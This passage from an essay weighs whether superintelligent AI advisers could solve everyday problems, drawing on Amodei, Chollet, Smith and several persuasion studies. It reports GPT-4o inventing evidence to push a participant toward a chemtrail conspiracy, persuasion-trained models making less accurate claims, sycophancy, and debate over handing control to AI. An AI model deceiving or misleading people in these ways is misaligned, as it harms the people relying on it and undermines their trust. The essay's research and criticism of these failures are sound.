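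Greater intelligence would matter most for finding remedies nobody has thought of. New remedies would be useful, since hardly any of the 54 gym programmes had a measurable effect after they ended. But somebody has to test them on people. With about 1,100 participants per programme, as in the gym programmes, a system with 50 million willing users could test about 45,000 at once. It would still have to wait a year to find out whether a habit lasts that long before it could build on the results.

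The most ambitious hope is that a superintelligence would redesign the institutions that get in people's way. Amodei suggests an AI system that gets people everything the government legally owes them and helps them follow confusing rules. That could greatly help someone who has never claimed a disability benefit because she couldn't work out the form, and it wouldn't require changing the rules.

Changing the rules is harder. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, point out that air traffic control still relies on mid-20th-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious. They argue that many limits on AI's power lie outside AI systems, so a system can't remove them by improving its own design. Changing rules is probably the weakest part of the optimists' case, because bad rules often survive when somebody benefits from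 them or nobody can agree on a replacement. A superintelligence might think of a compromise that everyone else had missed, but when people hide what they would accept, the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem limits every possible compromise.

### A coach or a pill

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei predicts that powerful AI will lead to solutions for everyday psychological problems that people don't usually consider illnesses. His examples include being quick to anger, having trouble focusing, feeling drowsy and reacting badly to change. He thinks these solutions might take five to ten years after powerful AI arrives, the same as his forecast for biology.

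He expects the progress to come from new drugs, tools that measure and adjust small groups of brain cells, better theories of how the brain works, and behavioural methods. The AI coach is one of the behavioural methods. The others are scientific advances that would reach people as treatments, whether or not anyone got better advice.

Amodei's reasons for optimism about everyday problems are almost entirely about treatments. Caffeine, modafinil and Ritalin already help people stay alert or focus, and he thinks many more such drugs probably exist, along with treatments that use light or magnetic fields. He calls the coach "very promising" but offers no evidence for it. His forecast could therefore come true even if AI advice added very little, for example if a new drug calmed a man who shouts at his children.

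A drug also has a practical advantage over a coach, because it would make the man less angry to begin with. The coach's advice works only if he remembers it when he is already angry. People forget to take pills too, but it is easier to take one at breakfast than to stay calm at bedtime.

Some people will refuse both. Amodei calls this the "opt-out problem" and worries that the people who make the worst decisions will reject technologies that could help them decide better, and so fall further behind. Similarly, on Lichess, weaker players were less willing to review their losses. Amodei thinks it would be wrong to force anyone, but he expects the problem to shrink because most people eventually adopt new health and consumer technologies.

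### Where better thinking might run out

Chollet compares improving intelligence to making a ball rounder, which suggests that much better thinking may not be possible. He describes intelligence as a "conversion ratio", and his earlier paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defined it as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Such a ratio has an upper limit, because nobody can learn more from evidence than it contains. A woman who has been on three dates with a man and wonders whether he would be a good father has three evenings to judge from, and a perfect reasoner would soon run out of things to infer from them. Chollet accepts that clever people fall somewhat short of the limit and that machines have more speed and memory, but he thinks people can get most of those advantages by using computers and other tools.

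The economist and blogger Noah Smith had raised a similar possibility a year earlier. He wrote that talking about mathematics with Terence Tao, one of the greatest living mathematicians, is like talking to a superhuman, but that Tao would sound like "a fairly smart normal dude" if asked where to get lunch. Smith thought AI would surpass Tao at mathematics but might never be much better than the most thoughtful people at recommending lunch or films.

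The example of Tao recommending lunch is a good one, but it favours the sceptics in two ways. First, lunch choices leave little room for improvement. If someone would rate the lunches near her office between 5 and 8 out of 10, and she usually picks a 7.5, perfect advice can add only half a point. Choosing a town to live in leaves much more room. Second, Tao has spent his life on mathematics, so he may be ordinary at recommending lunch only because he has never worked at it.

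Smith argues that AI could bring large gains even if it never becomes much cleverer than people. Companies can run more copies of it by building more data centres, whereas the supply of human experts grows slowly. It can also collect know-how spread among many people. Smith's example is Zeiss, a German company whose mirrors other firms can't match because each employee knows different tricks and nobody knows them all. And AI may learn patterns too complicated for anyone to state. Researchers spent decades looking for simple rules behind human language and made little progress, while language models learned to write fluently without such rules.

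Smith writes mainly about productivity, but all three arguments apply to everyday problems. Copying would give everyone a competent adviser at any hour, which helps most where other people already know the answer. A system could also collect the tricks that thousands of parents use to get a toddler into shoes. Finding complicated patterns would help if quarrels or bad moods fit such patterns. The Fragile Families Challenge results are discouraging on this point, though the sample may have been too small to reveal such patterns.

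AI's recent results in mathematics help test these views. In 2026, an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a statement in algebra that mathematicians had been unable to settle for 87 years. Smith notes that Tao turned to AI for help in understanding the solution. AI has also solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Mathematicians had the same axioms as the AI, much the same published work, and computers. They evidently weren't close to the limit of what anyone could work out from these, which counts heavily against Chollet's claim if he means it to cover every kind of thinking.

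The results are weaker evidence against Smith's claim about lunch, since he expected AI to overtake Tao at mathematics. They also don't show whether AI succeeded by being cleverer or by trying far more ideas than a person could. Mathematics suits both approaches because solving a problem requires no new data and a computer can often check a proof. A system can therefore make a million attempts and keep the one that works, whereas nobody can check a plan for saving a marriage without trying it. The results make a much better reasoner more plausible, but they are little evidence of how it would handle problems where the missing information is about another person. The current tie between AI systems and superforecasters is what we would expect if Smith is right, but it may not last.

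### Persuasion by facts

Even an adviser with no better ideas could do more good if it were better at getting people to act on the ideas they already have. *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, 2024) made this seem more plausible. More than 2,000 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and explained why, and most of them then discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which was instructed to change their minds. Their belief fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later. Many researchers had assumed that people hold such beliefs for reasons that have little to do with evidence, so no short conversation could have this effect.

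Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tried to find out why the conversations worked. In the first of two experiments, they changed one feature of the conversation at a time. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after talking to GPT-4, and the average rating beforehand was about 82.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Standard version | 10.9 |
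| The AI had instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| The AI's replies were about half as long | 13.8 |
| Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them | 9.1 |
| Researchers presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| The AI had instructions not to use facts or reasoned argument | 3.8 |

Removing the facts was the only change that made a clear difference. The other features may also matter somewhat, because the groups were small enough that the experiment could have missed anything less than a halving of the effect. In the second experiment, which used GPT-5.2, belief fell by 14.6 points after a conversation and by 11.8 after a single message that answered the person's own reasons, compared with 1.4 among people who talked to the AI about an unrelated topic. People who distrusted AI changed their minds less, but their belief still fell by about 11 points in pooled data.

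These people seem to have lacked insight, in that they hadn't heard the particular facts against their theory. Costello and colleagues suggest that a person with the same evidence might persuade them about as well. An AI system has an advantage because no person could know enough about every theory. But even with GPT-5.2, only 23% of those who had leaned towards believing their theory came to lean against it.

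This kind of persuasion could help when people fail to act because they doubt the advice. The directors of the Indian textile firms didn't believe that recording faults would raise profits, and a well-informed adviser might have convinced them sooner. Persuasion seems less likely to help someone who skips a run because it's raining, since she already believes running is good for her. The experiments measured what people believed, not what they did, and in the older experiments on exercise, strengthening people's intentions changed their behaviour by much less. An adviser that talked to her every evening might find something that worked, perhaps keeping her company on the run instead of giving her reasons. Nobody has tested whether a superhuman persuader could do this.

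A more capable model may not be much more persuasive either. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models with 76,977 people on 707 political issues. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and better instructions increased it by up to 27%. The researchers concluded that these methods mattered more than using a larger model or tailoring arguments to the person. None of the 19 models was close to superintelligence, so the pattern might not hold for superintelligent systems.

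In the same study, Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that the methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. The methods worked by getting models to use more of the information they could call up, and a model pushed to make more factual claims probably makes more false ones. An AI fitness coach trained only to get people to the gym might exaggerate the dangers of staying at home.

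### Persuasion towards bad choices

A system that can talk people out of a false belief can also talk them into one. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory to an AI that argued for it or against it. A version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against the theory and raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for it. The ordinary version was nearly as effective at promoting conspiracy theories, and it attempted to do so in 97% of conversations.

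One participant in the study was 49% sure that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. GPT-4o invented evidence for this, and the participant became 99% sure. In a second conversation, the model corrected its false claims, and the participant's certainty fell to 10%.

People couldn't easily tell which kind of adviser they had. They rated the AI that promoted the conspiracy theory as more informative and collaborative than the one that argued against it, and about equally unbiased. This makes it risky to choose an adviser by how helpful it feels.

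When Costello and colleagues told the model to use only accurate arguments, it became about two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, with the effect falling to 4.6 points, but remained almost as effective at debunking them. GPT-5.2 refused almost every request to promote one. Developers can therefore give the truth an advantage. But the model still increased belief in the theories, about nine in ten of which were false, when only 6% of its claims were clearly false. It could apparently mislead people by choosing which true things to mention.

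The benefit of a more capable adviser therefore depends on its aims. An adviser that can talk a man into finishing his physiotherapy can also talk him into an expensive gym contract that he won't use, and the more persuasive it is, the more a bad aim harms him. An adviser can have a bad aim without its developer intending it, as the spread of sycophancy has shown. Even with good intentions, the right aim can be hard to choose. Amodei wants a coach that helps people become the "best version" of themselves, but if a woman could be either a promoted lawyer or a mother who is home by six, someone has to decide which version is best.

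Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading anyone to act against their own interests. If they are right, the worst fears about superhuman manipulation are exaggerated. But skilled fraudsters already persuade people to give away their savings, and an AI system no more persuasive than they are could work on millions of victims at a time instead of a few.

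### Letting the system act

A system can avoid the need for persuasion by doing the job itself. Suppose a household pays too much for electricity, and take some invented figures. An AI system finds a better tariff with chance 0.9. The advice gets through with chance 0.6, someone gets round to switching with chance 0.4, and switching saves money with chance 0.9. Advice then helps in

0.9 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.194,

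or about 19% of cases. A system that always found a better tariff would raise this to only 22%. But if the original system could make the switch itself, the household would only have to describe its needs correctly. If the chance of that is 0.8, the system helps in

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.648,

or about 65% of cases.

Delegation removes the third of the five conditions, because the user no longer has to follow advice. It also removes half of the second, since the user doesn't have to understand an answer but still has to explain what they want. An agent can misunderstand what the user wants, as when one of Anthropic's agents bought its owner a second copy of a snowboard he already had. The other three conditions remain. Suppliers may also withdraw a cheap tariff once every household has an agent, because the tariff may depend on most customers never switching.

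People also can't delegate a task when the benefit comes from doing it themselves. An AI system can book someone a swimming lane and order their goggles, but it can't swim for them. It can't learn algebra for a student, or apologise to a man's sister in a way that shows he is sorry.

### Who stays in charge

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about how much people should delegate to AI. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters compare this to driving, saying that people should drive far less once self-driving cars have a better safety record than human drivers.

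Mills also cited a February interview in which Amodei argued for handing decisions to AI when lives or safety are at stake. Rivals objected to such thinking without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Amodei distinguishes AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He wants democratic processes to keep control of AI, even if that means losing some efficiency. He also accused rivals of talking about human control while building much the same products. Williams (2026), in *Dario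 Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks Amodei's own writing supports the opposite reading.

Both sides can find support in Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He doubts that governments will or should let AI run their economic policy. But as Mills notes, he also describes a possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people.

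Many people who build AI seem to expect humans to hand control over to it, though often they don't welcome this. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes someone at a large AI company who expects a hopefully benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. He said he didn't prefer this outcome, but it was better than everyone dying. The Harvard Crimson reported in *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) that Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, uses this phrase for the expectation. He says people share it because they think a handover is inevitable, not because they think it is good.

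Letting an AI system pay the gas bill is a much smaller step than letting one run a country, and a household can normally cancel the service. But the distinction between governing and completing a task is less clear in one person's life than it sounds. Booking a dentist appointment, planning meals, replying to friends and choosing which job adverts to show someone are all tasks. A system that did all of these for ten years would greatly influence how its user lived, even though she had only ever given it tasks.

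The comparison with driving is convincing because nearly everyone agrees that the goal is to arrive safely, and anyone can count the crashes. Paying bills on time is similar. But when a family decides whether an elderly father should move in, they may disagree about what would count as a good result, and they will never see how the alternative would have gone. People may also want to make some choices themselves, presumably including whom to marry, even if they choose worse. Amodei has said there will be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge" for this reason.

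People may also lose the ability to check what the system does. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within 20 years nobody will understand finance or politics. A household could lose track of its own finances much sooner. A couple whose agent has managed their money since they married may not be able to tell whether it is doing a good job, just as Anthropic's employees didn't notice when a weaker model bargained for them.

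Making the system ask before it does anything important is a safeguard, but each request for approval gives people another chance to back out of their own plans, which delegation was supposed to help prevent. Someone who has to approve every transfer into savings can say no in December, and again in January when the credit card bill arrives. Automatic enrolment in pensions is a good compromise because employees can leave whenever they like, but most employees in the American study stayed at the low default. If people rarely overrule their AI systems, whoever chooses the default settings will make many decisions for them.

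A person can also give up control on purpose. A gambler could tell his AI system on Monday to block every betting site for a year and ignore him if he changes his mind, then order it to lift the block on Saturday night. If the system obeys the new order, the block protects him no better than his own willpower would. If it refuses, it is overruling its owner because of his earlier request. A more intelligent system might be better at guessing which instruction he will be glad it followed a year later, but he would have to let it decide between them.
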